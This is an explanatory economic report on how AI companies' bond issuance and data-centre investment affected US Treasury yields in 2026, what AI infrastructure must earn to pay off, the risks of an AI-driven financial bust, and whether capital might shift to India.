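AI borrowing has probably raised long-term US interest rates, but only slightly. The investment it pays for may have raised them more, because it adds to demand when inflation is already high. Most of the rise in 2026 probably has other causes, mainly an oil shock and a central bank that is raising rates, though nobody has yet isolated AI's share.

### Two ways AI could push up yields

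SBI Mutual Fund's claim is about the supply of bonds. When Alphabet sells 30-year bonds, the insurers and pension funds that buy them have less money for 30-year Treasuries, the US government's bonds, so the government has to offer a higher yield. *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury* (Ma, 2026) describes this as the opposite of the usual worry that government borrowing leaves too little money for companies.

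Issuing long-term bonds puts more upward pressure on yields than issuing short-term ones because long-term bonds are riskier to hold. If yields rise from 5% to 6%, a 30-year bond loses about 14% of its value and a two-year bond loses less than 2%. Investors want extra return for taking that risk, and they want more of it when there are more long-term bonds to hold. Economists call this extra return the term premium.

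AI spending can also raise interest rates by increasing investment. Interest rates balance what people want to save against what companies, households and governments want to borrow and invest. If companies decide to build $800 billion of data centers and nobody wants to save more, rates rise until someone else cuts back, such as a family that puts off buying a house. Expectations of faster growth push rates up further, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. Economists use the term natural rate for the interest rate that balances saving and investment without pushing inflation up or down.

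This second route, through the balance of saving and investment, applies to all AI spending, while only the part that companies borrow adds to the supply of bonds. If Amazon pays cash for a data center, it can't put that cash into Treasuries or return it to shareholders who would have reinvested it.

At a conference in August, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh recalled that economists used to worry about too much saving and too few good investments. Now, he said, ever-larger pools of capital are going into AI infrastructure, which probably accounts for more than half of this year's growth in business capital spending (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*).

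Whichever route matters more, AI companies are unlikely to cut back much when rates rise. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the builders are too eager for higher rates to deter much of the development. Other borrowers would then have to cut back more.

### How the borrowing compares

The Bank of England said in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is a lot for a handful of companies, but much less than the US government borrows.

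| Borrowing | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the largest cloud companies, all currencies | 2026 | over $300 billion |
| AI-related debt worldwide (Morgan Stanley forecast) | 2026 | $570 billion |
| All US investment-grade corporate bonds (UBS forecast) | 2026 | $1.8 trillion |
| US federal deficit | one year | about $2 trillion |
| Treasury's sales of 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds | January–September 2026 | $800 billion |

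The UBS forecast, reported in *UBS Raises Tech Bond Issuance Forecast 20% to $360B*, assigns a fifth of the total to technology companies. The hyperscalers' share is smaller because many of their bonds aren't in dollars. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) counted about $170 billion of hyperscaler bonds by 26 June, more than a third of them in euros, Canadian dollars, yen and other currencies. If that proportion holds all year, the companies will sell roughly $200 billion of dollar bonds, or 11% of the US corporate total.

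These comparisons understate the hyperscalers' importance for two reasons. Most companies sell bonds largely to replace old ones, but the hyperscalers had little old debt to replace, so nearly all of their bond sales are new borrowing. Their bonds also have long maturities, averaging 16.5 years for the about $160 billion of dollar bonds they sold in the first three quarters of 2026. That amount equals a fifth of what the Treasury raised in long-term bonds.

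The five companies sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. The federal deficit was already about $1.8 trillion in 2024, and since then the hyperscalers' annual borrowing has grown by at least as much as the government's. This helps explain why bond investors talk about them so much.

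Bond figures leave out some long-term borrowing. A company can take out a floating-rate loan and then sign a swap, a contract in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The bank on the other side takes on the risk that rates will change and usually sells Treasuries or similar contracts to get rid of it, so investors have to absorb much the same risk as if the company had sold a long-term bond. An analyst quoted in Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* estimated that technology borrowers' swaps in a single quarter were equivalent to about $50 billion of 10-year bonds. By comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of 10-year notes in a whole year.

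### What happened to yields in 2026

The table shows Treasury yields at the end of 2025 and on 3 December 2026, the latter from 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

| Treasury | End of 2025 | 3 December 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 3.5% | 4.86% | 1.4 |
| 10-year | 4.2% | 5.07% | 0.9 |
| 30-year | 4.8% | 5.42% | 0.6 |

The two-year yield rose more than twice as much as the 30-year yield. If a large supply of long-term bonds were the main cause, the 30-year yield should have risen most. Two-year yields mostly follow what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, so the pattern looks like an ordinary central bank rate increase. Bond supply may still have made long-term yields rise more than they otherwise would have.

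The timing also suggests a cause other than AI. Hyperscalers began borrowing heavily in the autumn of 2025, yet US long-term yields changed little from late November until early March, according to the BIS (2026). Yields began to rise after war broke out with Iran, when investors began to expect higher inflation and higher policy rates. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reported that Brent crude oil traded near $100 a barrel in August, passed that level in October and was still at $95.75 on 2 December.

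Wong noted in August, in *Surge in bond yields raises new black swan risk*, that yields also rose in Britain, Germany and Japan. Those countries have no AI building boom on the American scale, but all are exposed to oil prices. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investors move money between countries and hyperscalers now borrow in several currencies.

The 10-year yield moved most sharply between late August and mid-September, when it rose from 4.64% to 5%. It fell to 4.84% by early November, then climbed again. On 4 December, after a report that the US had lost jobs in November, yields fell by 6 to 9 basis points in a day, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国国债收益率延续跌势，各期限债券日内下跌6至9个基点* (2026). One piece of economic news can therefore move yields about twice as much as the announcement of a typical hyperscaler bond.

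### What the hyperscalers pay over Treasuries

The effect of AI borrowing is much clearer in the hyperscalers' own bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* reports that hyperscalers' spreads, the extra yield they pay over Treasuries of the same maturity, have widened by around 30 basis points this year. Other companies' spreads have not widened in this way. In August, Warsh said corporate spreads in general were close to the low end of their historical range.

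In September, the manager of the Federal Reserve's market operations attributed the wide hyperscaler spreads to the amount and maturity of the debt, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The gap between what hyperscalers pay on 30-year and 10-year bonds has also diverged from the same gap for other nonfinancial companies, as one would expect if investors were tiring of very long AI debt.

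Thirty basis points on $300 billion of bonds costs $900 million a year. That is about a tenth of a percent of the hyperscalers' current capex, so it gives them little reason to borrow less.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that wider spreads should reduce the pressure on the government. When a hyperscaler's bond yields almost as much as a Treasury, some investors treat them as substitutes. As the spread grows, the bond becomes more like other corporate debt and attracts different buyers. MSCI accepts that the sheer amount of AI debt could still raise yields. Its argument is also limited because a 30-year bond exposes its owner to changes in interest rates whoever issued it, so investors may want a higher term premium even if they would never swap a Treasury for an Amazon bond.

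BNY, a bank that looks after securities for large investors, saw what it called a modest shift from Treasuries toward corporate bonds this summer. Its clients' holdings of long-term Treasuries started to fall in late June, while yields and hyperscaler spreads rose together, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* treats hyperscalers as a further cause of higher long-term yields, on top of the main ones.

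### Attempts to measure AI's share

The most direct study is by Leilei Lu and Fan Xia of AMRO, an organization that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reported that they compared days when hyperscalers announced new bonds with other days between January 2023 and October 2026. They excluded two announcements made on the same day as major economic data releases, because they could not have separated the effects. They also excluded two bond exchanges, leaving 14 deals.

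On those 14 days, the 10-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more than on other days. Real yields, which exclude expected inflation, accounted for 3.1 basis points of that rise. In a separate breakdown, the term premium rose by 2.5 basis points, while the change in expected short-term rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Lu and Xia conclude that investors wanted more return for holding long-term debt and may also have been reacting to how much investment the AI boom needs.

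The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Companies announce their capex plans when they report results, so investors learn little new about investment from a bond sale a few days or weeks later.

It is very unlikely that each deal raised yields permanently, which would mean that 14 of them added about 53 basis points. AMRO cites BIS research suggesting that the effect is short-lived, and hedging is a plausible explanation. Banks about to take on billions of dollars of new bonds often sell Treasuries to protect themselves from rate changes, then buy them back once they have sold the new bonds to investors. This would push yields up for a day or two and then let them fall. But investors often expect a large deal before the company announces it, so some of the effect may come too early for the study to measure.

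In June, PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* divided the rise in the 10-year Treasury yield into the short-term rates that investors expected and the term premium. The yield had risen by 51 basis points since the day before the Iran conflict. Expected rates accounted for 38 of those points and the term premium for 13. PIMCO concluded that the effect of AI on Treasury yields "appears overstated".

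On that estimate, AI bond supply could explain at most a quarter of the increase up to late May, even if it caused the whole change in the term premium. Other companies had also been selling fewer 30-year bonds, which made room for the hyperscalers' bonds. But the calculation ends before the summer, when long-term Treasury yields and hyperscaler spreads rose together. It also relies on a model, because nobody can observe the term premium directly.

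A rough calculation gives a similar scale. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that interest rates rise by about 2 basis points when federal debt rises by 1% of GDP. Large technology companies have borrowed about $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). That is roughly 1.6% of GDP, and if investors treated it like government debt, it would raise rates by about 3 basis points. Counting twice as much debt, to allow for smaller AI borrowers and swaps, would give about 6. Corporate debt isn't the same as government debt, and the rule doesn't cover unusually long bonds, so the true effect could be several times larger and still be a small part of the 0.9 percentage points by which the 10-year yield has risen.

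Central bankers have supported the idea that AI borrowing raises interest rates but have not estimated the size of the effect. Asked about rising yields at a press conference in September, Warsh said that "the competition for capital is real" and that it was part of the reason, along with a stronger economy and the war. The staff report to the September meeting mentioned AI debt, geopolitics and uncertainty about the government's program to buy back its own bonds, but attributed these explanations to market commentary.

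Warsh did not mention the federal deficit, although Roytburg notes that most bond investors attribute higher long-term yields to it. As Fed chair, Warsh prefers to leave budget policy to Congress, so his omission is weak evidence about how much the deficit matters. The deficit explains why yields are high better than it explains why they rose this year, since investors had known for years that it would be large.

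### AI, inflation and the Federal Reserve

AI can also raise yields by adding to inflation, which leads the Federal Reserve to raise rates. PIMCO counts this effect as a change in expected policy, and so as evidence that AI is not the cause. If the building boom is one reason the Fed is raising rates, AI caused some of the 38 basis points. AMRO's study would also miss this effect, because a bond announcement contains almost no news about inflation.

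US consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to July on the Fed's preferred measure, well above its 2% target. At the Fed's July rate-setting meeting, staff blamed tariffs, the war's effect on energy and other costs, and the surge in demand from AI construction, according to the Federal Reserve. Chips and steel for data centers had become much more expensive, and smartphones and computers cost more too.

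Several officials thought AI had raised prices for only a few kinds of goods, while several others thought it was already raising prices more widely by adding to total demand. A few thought it was too early to know. By late October, several officials believed price pressure was spreading beyond the industries that supply data centers, according to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026).

The Fed raised its benchmark rate by a quarter point in September, to 3.75–4%, and kept it there in October by ten votes to two. Nearly all officials expected to raise it again. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that, at the start of December, investors had fully priced in another quarter-point rise on 9 December.

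Investors don't seem to expect high inflation to last. On 3 December the 10-year Treasury yielded 5.07%, and the inflation-protected version yielded 2.93%. The two would pay the same if inflation averaged about 2.1%, so most of the ordinary Treasury's yield is a real return.

In the same Metrobank article, Jonathan Hill, an inflation strategist at Barclays, said that rising real yields with fairly steady inflation expectations fit an AI investment boom. The same pattern also fits a central bank that investors trust to bring inflation down. In July, the Fed's staff found that real yields had driven the latest rise in yields, and attributed it largely to expectations of higher policy rates. It isn't possible to tell from real yields how much of the rise is due to AI.

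In Wachter and Wachter's model, the effect of AI investment on the risk-free rate is about half a percentage point, far more than any estimate of the effect of bond supply. That figure is a model result rather than a measured effect.

### Could AI bring rates down?

Many economists expect AI to reduce inflation eventually. If companies can produce more with the same workers and equipment, their costs fall and competition should bring prices down. Warsh has said he is optimistic about this, but the committee he chairs still raised rates in September.

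Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, May 2026) that inflation depends on whether AI raises productivity faster than it raises the cost of adopting it. Lenzu argued that the costs can come first. Companies have to reorganize their work, prepare their data and connect new systems to old ones before they see much benefit.

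For example, suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 1,000 units a year. It moves five of them to an AI project, and output falls to 950 while the wage bill stays the same, so labor costs per unit rise about 5%. Two years later the system works, all 100 employees are back at their old jobs, and they produce 1,150 units, so labor costs per unit are 13% lower than at the start. Economists call this path the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

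Investors and households may also spend more because they expect the later gains. Demand then grows before supply does, which pushes prices up. Fed officials disagree about how long the gains will take to arrive.

Interest rates may not be low even if AI lowers inflation. Lower inflation reduces the part of a yield that compensates lenders for rising prices, but faster growth raises the real part. In early 2000, after several years of strong productivity growth and moderate inflation, the 10-year Treasury yielded more than 6%.

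Lenzu argues that the effect on the natural rate depends on whether AI raises growth temporarily or permanently. If AI makes the economy 5% larger over ten years, for example, and growth then returns to its old pace, the natural rate rises only during the transition. If AI speeds up growth permanently, for instance by helping scientists make discoveries faster, the natural rate stays higher. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity so far vary widely enough to include both possibilities.

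A productive AI industry could hold rates down if the income it creates goes mostly to people who save a large share of what they earn, while displaced workers cut their spending. Saving would then rise and demand would weaken. Lenzu raises this possibility but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

The Fed has to set rates before it knows whether output is rising because demand is overheating or because the economy can produce more. The two look the same in the data, and it may take years to tell them apart. Warsh has asked an internal task force to study what AI means for future policy, which is due to report by the end of 2026.

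## What happens if AI revenues fall short?

AI data centers have to earn a lot of money quickly, because most of their cost is chips that last about five years. If revenues fall well short, shareholders will probably take most of the losses. Banks and funds have lent enough to AI companies to make a wider financial crisis possible, but so far the damage has been mainly to the shares of AI companies.

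### What the spending has to earn

Suppose companies own $1 trillion of data centers, divided in the same proportions as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. They have $680 billion of computing equipment that lasts five years and $320 billion of buildings and power infrastructure that last thirty. The companies borrow half the money at 6%, and the owners want 14% on the other half, so the assets have to return 10% overall.

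The income they need is calculated like a mortgage payment, as an equal yearly sum that pays back the cost and provides the return. For an asset that costs C and lasts n years, at a return of r, the yearly sum is C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). The equipment has to bring in $179 billion a year and the buildings $34 billion, for a total of $213 billion. That is income after electricity, staff and other running costs, so sales have to be higher.

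About $147 billion of the $213 billion covers depreciation. If income were 30% lower, almost nothing would be left for lenders or owners after depreciation. The owners could keep paying interest for a few years by not replacing old chips, so a shortfall would probably reduce orders for new chips well before it caused defaults.

| Assumptions | Yearly income needed on $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| 10% return, chips last five years | $213 billion |
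| 11% return, chips last five years | $221 billion |
| 10% return, chips last four years | $248 billion |
| 10% return, chips last three years | $307 billion |
| 15% return, all assets lose 25% of their value a year | $400 billion |

The last row uses the assumptions of Wachter and Wachter, who treat AI investment as riskier and its assets as shorter-lived.

Financing costs, which SBI Mutual Fund emphasized, matter much less for the project as a whole than how long the chips keep earning. If the interest rate on the debt rises from 6% to 7%, the overall return needed rises to 10.5%, and the companies need about $4 billion more a year, an increase of less than 2%. If the owners also want an extra percentage point of return, the increase is about $7 billion. Losing one year of chip life costs $35 billion.

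Interest rates matter far more to owners who have borrowed heavily. If debt funded 90% of the $1 trillion, an extra percentage point of interest would cost $9 billion in the first year and cut the owners' return on their own $100 billion from 14% to 5%. Companies with fixed-rate debt would avoid the extra cost until they needed to borrow again.

The example is close to the industry's real size. The five hyperscalers' capex for 2024 through 2026 totals about $1.4 trillion. Subtracting their pre-boom 2022 spending of $155 billion from each year leaves about $940 billion. On the first row's assumptions, that investment needs roughly $200 billion a year.

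### What AI earns now

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate it takes in $68 billion a year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion. Together that is $118 billion a year, which must also cover staff and all other expenses besides computing.

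The two laboratories' entire revenue is therefore about 60% of the $200 billion. Many of the data centers that companies paid for in 2026 have yet to open, and the data centers also serve Google's and Meta's own products and thousands of other businesses, so this doesn't show that they are losing money. Cloud companies sold $168 billion of services in the third quarter, but that includes ordinary computing. It also includes much of what the laboratories spend, so adding the laboratories' revenue to cloud sales would count some money twice.

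Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast requires about $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue by 2032. Revenue would have to grow by 78% a year for six years to reach that from $118 billion. If AI revenue of every kind is already $300 billion, which is a guess, it would have to grow by 52% a year.

Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, though its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed flat for two months. That revenue is now about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its annualized revenue, which is an informal measure, so the two flat months could partly reflect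 the method.

The laboratories have based their spending plans on continued growth. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its current annual revenue. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If all of that fell due in 2027–29, it would cost $250 billion a year, five times OpenAI's current annual revenue.

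Investors are covering the difference for now. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, nearly as much as its annualized revenue. It has about $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at this rate, but it will use cash faster as its commitments fall due. A data center whose tenant depends on OpenAI therefore relies on both OpenAI's customers and its investors. OpenAI has had trouble completing its latest $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its valuation.

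### What the builders must believe

Wachter and Wachter instead start with the investment and work out the growth that would justify it. They assume companies add data centers until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. In their model, the AI sector's output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is its capital (mainly data centers and chips) and z is its productivity. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, so each extra data center earns less than the one before. Companies will therefore double their capital only if they think productivity has doubled too.

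The calculation starts with the $155 billion that the hyperscalers spent in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out every year, $155 billion is enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 through 2027, the companies' actual and forecast capex comes to $2.45 trillion. About $1.4 trillion of that replaces worn-out capital, and the other $1.05 trillion enlarges the stock to $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times its old size. The managers who approved the spending must therefore believe that AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

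Wachter and Wachter assume that after 2027 there are two more chances of an equally large jump in productivity, each with a probability of 50%.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | AI investment per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
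| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

In the moderate scenario, the spending up to 2027 pays off, but annual investment falls from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion because companies have the data centers they want and only need to replace what wears out. The $441 billion would be about 1.1% of GDP in 2031, far below SBI Mutual Fund's 3.6%. AI capital spending could therefore fall by more than half even if revenue meets expectations, and chip makers that had planned for more growth would still suffer.

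Even the moderate scenario is far more optimistic than some other research. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which tasks AI can do and estimated that it would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

The study measures what managers believe, so it isn't evidence that they are right. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, as the builders of fiber networks were in the 1990s. They could also be racing each other, with each company building as though it will win most of the market. Applying the method to one company at a time gives a productivity jump of 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, and it is hard to see how both companies can be right about the same technology. Managers could also be too cautious and invest less than the technology warrants.

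The 50% probabilities are also assumptions. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because data support it. The wide range of outcomes is more informative than any single row. If the managers are wrong, Wachter and Wachter expect investments to lose money, share prices to fall, and companies to miss interest payments and perhaps go bankrupt.

### How much growth depends on AI investment

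The US economy grew by 2.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, or 0.4 percentage points. According to the Federal Reserve economists' project data, investment in data centers rose by $120 billion a year over the same period, which is also 0.4% of GDP.

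Both figures appear to count imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. If equipment is 68% of the spending and three-quarters of it is imported, about half of the spending counts toward GDP. On that basis, AI investment added about 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2025, a tenth of the total. The three-quarters is an assumption, but AI's share of growth would be well below half with any realistic import share.

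The claim that AI explained all of US growth in late 2025 is therefore hard to defend. An analyst can get that result by taking a single weak quarter, counting all spending on computers and software, and leaving out imports. Pantheon also found that companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk without AI, but equipment is a small part of the economy, while consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP. Some of the workers and money that went into data centers would also have been used elsewhere.

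AI has probably added more to growth in 2026. If data center investment rises from about $180 billion a year at the end of 2025 to the $520 billion that Furman expects at the end of 2026, the increase is about 1.1% of GDP, or roughly 0.5% after subtracting imports. The two investment figures come from slightly different methods, so this estimate is rough. If spending then stayed level in 2027, growth would lose that half a point. If spending fell by half, that would directly lower GDP by about 0.4%, slowing the economy but not causing a recession by itself. Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips and memory, would lose much of the business.

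Falling share prices could hurt growth more than the lost construction. Economists often estimate that households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar they lose in shares. At that rate, if American households lost $10 trillion, they would cut their spending by about $300 billion a year, or nearly 1% of GDP. Companies whose share prices fell might also hire less.

### The fall in chip stocks

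On 5 November 2026 the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, fell 12.25%. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) reported double-digit losses at major chip makers and their equipment suppliers. Like Kaul, the news agency AFP linked the fall to possible limits on data center construction after the elections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026).

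The index fell again, by 10.73% on 20 November and 7.88% on 24 November (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had done so two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, while shares in Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell less than 1%.

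The clearest market reaction to revenue news came on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing. The chip index fell 6.4%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12%. This resembles SBI Mutual Fund's warning a month earlier that doubts about one developer's revenue could quickly reduce the value of companies that supply computing. But Nvidia had its own problems that week, as its chief executive had just testified to a Senate committee and the company had said it would file its quarterly report late. Anthropic's shares barely moved, so investors may have been marking down OpenAI and its suppliers more than AI as a whole.

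After that fall, the index was 36% below its record of 22 June but still 32% higher than at the end of 2025. Chip stocks have lost their large spring gains, but most long-term shareholders are still ahead.

AI share prices could fall further even if profits hold up, because valuations are high. In 2025 the typical AI share cost 31 times the company's expected profit per share for the next year, compared with 19 times for the wider market, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. If investors had paid only 19 times the same expected profit, the price would have fallen by 39%.

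### When lenders lose money

A data center can lose value even while its tenant pays the full rent. For example, a building that brings in $60 million a year is worth $1 billion to investors who want a 6% return. If they later want 6.67%, they will pay only $900 million. If debt funded 90% of the building, the owner's entire $100 million stake is gone, and the lenders bear any further loss.

| Share of the project funded by debt | Fall in value that wipes out the owners | Lenders' loss if value falls by 30% |
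|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | none |
| 75% | 25% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 22% |

Debt funds 90% of Meta's Hyperion project, but Meta has given the lenders a guarantee, so it would bear much of any fall in the project's value if it left. Other projects have weaker tenants or no guarantee.

A developer whose building loses value can avoid default as long as the rent covers the interest. Trouble usually starts when the loan has to be renewed. Suppose a developer owes $750 million on a building that was worth $1 billion, and its value drops by 20% to $800 million. A new lender that lends 75% of the value will offer $600 million, so the developer has to find another $150 million or give up the building. Private credit loans to AI companies run for less than five years on average, so many borrowers will have to refinance around 2030, when the first large generation of chips is also due for replacement.

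Defaults would come sooner if a tenant stopped paying. If OpenAI's customers spent less than expected and its investors refused to make up the difference, OpenAI would have to renegotiate its computing contracts. Oracle would then receive less but still owe its own landlords and bondholders. Microsoft could absorb such a loss much more easily because it earns large profits from other products.

Nvidia would also have to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity, as it promised in 2025, while its own chip sales were falling. Chicago Booth calls this kind of supplier support one of the least transparent parts of AI finance and says nobody can measure it reliably.

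### A share crash or a banking crisis?

The dotcom crash and the 2008 crisis are the usual models for how an AI bust might end. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the US recession of 2001 lasted only eight months and the large banks survived. Shareholders had supplied most of the money for the dotcoms, so the losses fell mostly on them rather than on lenders. Before the 2008 crisis, banks and investment funds had bought mortgages with borrowed money, much of it due within days or months. When house prices fell, lenders couldn't tell who had the losses and stopped lending to almost everyone.

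Early in the AI boom, hyperscalers paid for data centers out of profits, so a bad investment would have hurt only their own shareholders. They now increasingly use outside investors, private credit and complex financing structures. Columbia Business School, summarizing Van Nieuwerburgh's research, warns that this change spreads AI risk through the whole financial system.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, similarly calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says trouble in one market is now more likely to reach others. The financing is circular because the same companies can be suppliers, customers and investors. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that rents the chip maker's products from a cloud company. If the developer's revenue falls short, all three companies lose.

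The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve counted a little over $800 billion of debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies, and PIMCO counted $822 billion of future leases. The remaining $2.4 trillion or so probably consists largely of contracts to buy chips, energy and computing. If a hyperscaler cut back, its suppliers would either lose those orders or insist on payment for things it no longer needed.

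According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Federal Reserve reported in November that the biggest American bank holding companies also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance. That figure covers large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose entities, private credit funds and utilities. By comparison, the American subprime mortgage market was about $1.3 trillion in 2007.

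The comparison with subprime shows that $1 trillion is enough to matter, but the loans are very different. Much of the exposure is to companies like Microsoft, which would keep making money in an AI bust. A 10% loss on the $1 trillion would be $100 billion. American banks together earned about $270 billion in 2024, so they could cover that out of a year's profits, though the loss would fall heavily on a few of them. Banks also have more capital than they did in 2007, and a multi-year data center loan can't be called in overnight, as much of the funding for mortgages was. A banking crisis would probably require much larger losses, or losses at funds that the banks had also lent to.

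Hedge funds could spread losses faster than banks could. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $400 and holds $500 of shares and bonds. If its AI shares fall and it loses $25, it has only $75 of its own money to support $475 of investments. To return to $5 of investments for each $1 of its own, it has to sell $100 of them, and it may sell government bonds because they are easiest to sell. A 5% loss therefore leads it to sell more than 20% of its remaining investments. The Bank of England says such selling contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields, and that a severe fall in shares could lead investors to sell government bonds on a larger scale.

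A fall in share prices partly tested this system in November. In the week before the report came out, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar. Hedge funds made the fall worse as they reduced their borrowing, but the effects on other markets were limited and the British financial system held up. This supports the comparison with 2001, but it is a weaker test of lenders, because AI companies were still paying their rent and interest and share prices partly recovered within days.

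A severe AI bust would most likely begin as a crash in share prices. It would probably become a credit problem only if large tenants broke their contracts or many loans came up for renewal while values were low. Several quarters of weak revenue would be more dangerous than another one-day fall of 12%.

### Why revenues might be enough

The optimistic case starts with demand. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is twelve times what it was a year ago, and the company made an operating loss of only $567 million on $17 billion of sales. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge linked to employees' donations, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% a quarter earlier. Anthropic can therefore pay for its computing mostly from sales.

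OpenAI's bad autumn may be weak evidence about total demand. Forlini links it partly to the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2, and reports that Google's latest model is gaining users. Customers who leave OpenAI for Google or Anthropic still use data centers. The shift hurts companies that depend on OpenAI, such as Oracle, but it doesn't leave the industry with too much capacity.

Many of the tenants could also get through a few weak years. The hyperscalers have other profitable businesses, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The September total alone would cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate of $17.5 billion a quarter, even with no revenue. Anthropic's commitments are far larger, at $895 billion, so it could withstand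 a delay in growth but would still need growth to resume.

Nolan reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing than for computing under contracts of several years, and that this extra cost was the main reason it made an operating loss. This is the best evidence that computing is scarce, because in a glut, owners with empty data centers would offer short-term deals at a discount. Cheap short-term capacity would therefore be an early sign of trouble that could appear before AI revenues fell. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with its own long-term capacity as new data centers open, so the companies that now charge it the highest prices will need to find other customers.

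## Would an AI slowdown send capital to India?

If investors lose interest in AI shares gradually, some of their money will probably go to India. In November 2026, while AI shares were falling, foreign investors bought more Indian shares than in any previous month. But oil became cheaper at the same time, which also helps India. In a global financial crisis, foreigners would probably sell Indian shares along with everything else.

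### How the money would move

SBI Mutual Fund argues that the AI trade drew money from most other assets, so a weaker AI trade should release it. India could attract some of that money because its market has few large AI companies and so has little to lose when they fall. Analysts made this point in November, when IANS's *FPIs return to Dalal Street, invest Rs 53,739 crore in November* (2026) described India as "widely viewed as a non-AI trade".

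Falling share prices don't by themselves free money to invest elsewhere. When a fund sells $1 million of Nvidia shares, it can invest the cash in India, but that cash came from a buyer who can no longer invest it there. If the price then drops by a third, the buyer loses about $333,000 and no other market gains it. The $4 trillion in market value that Nasdaq companies lost in one week of November was therefore not money that investors could have moved to India.

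Capital can still move between countries. If Korean households buy Samsung shares from an American fund, the fund can spend the proceeds on Indian shares. AI companies also raise money when they sell bonds or new shares, and investors would have to put that money elsewhere if the sales stopped. SBI Funds' argument is strongest for this money, although much of it comes from bond investors, who would probably buy other bonds.

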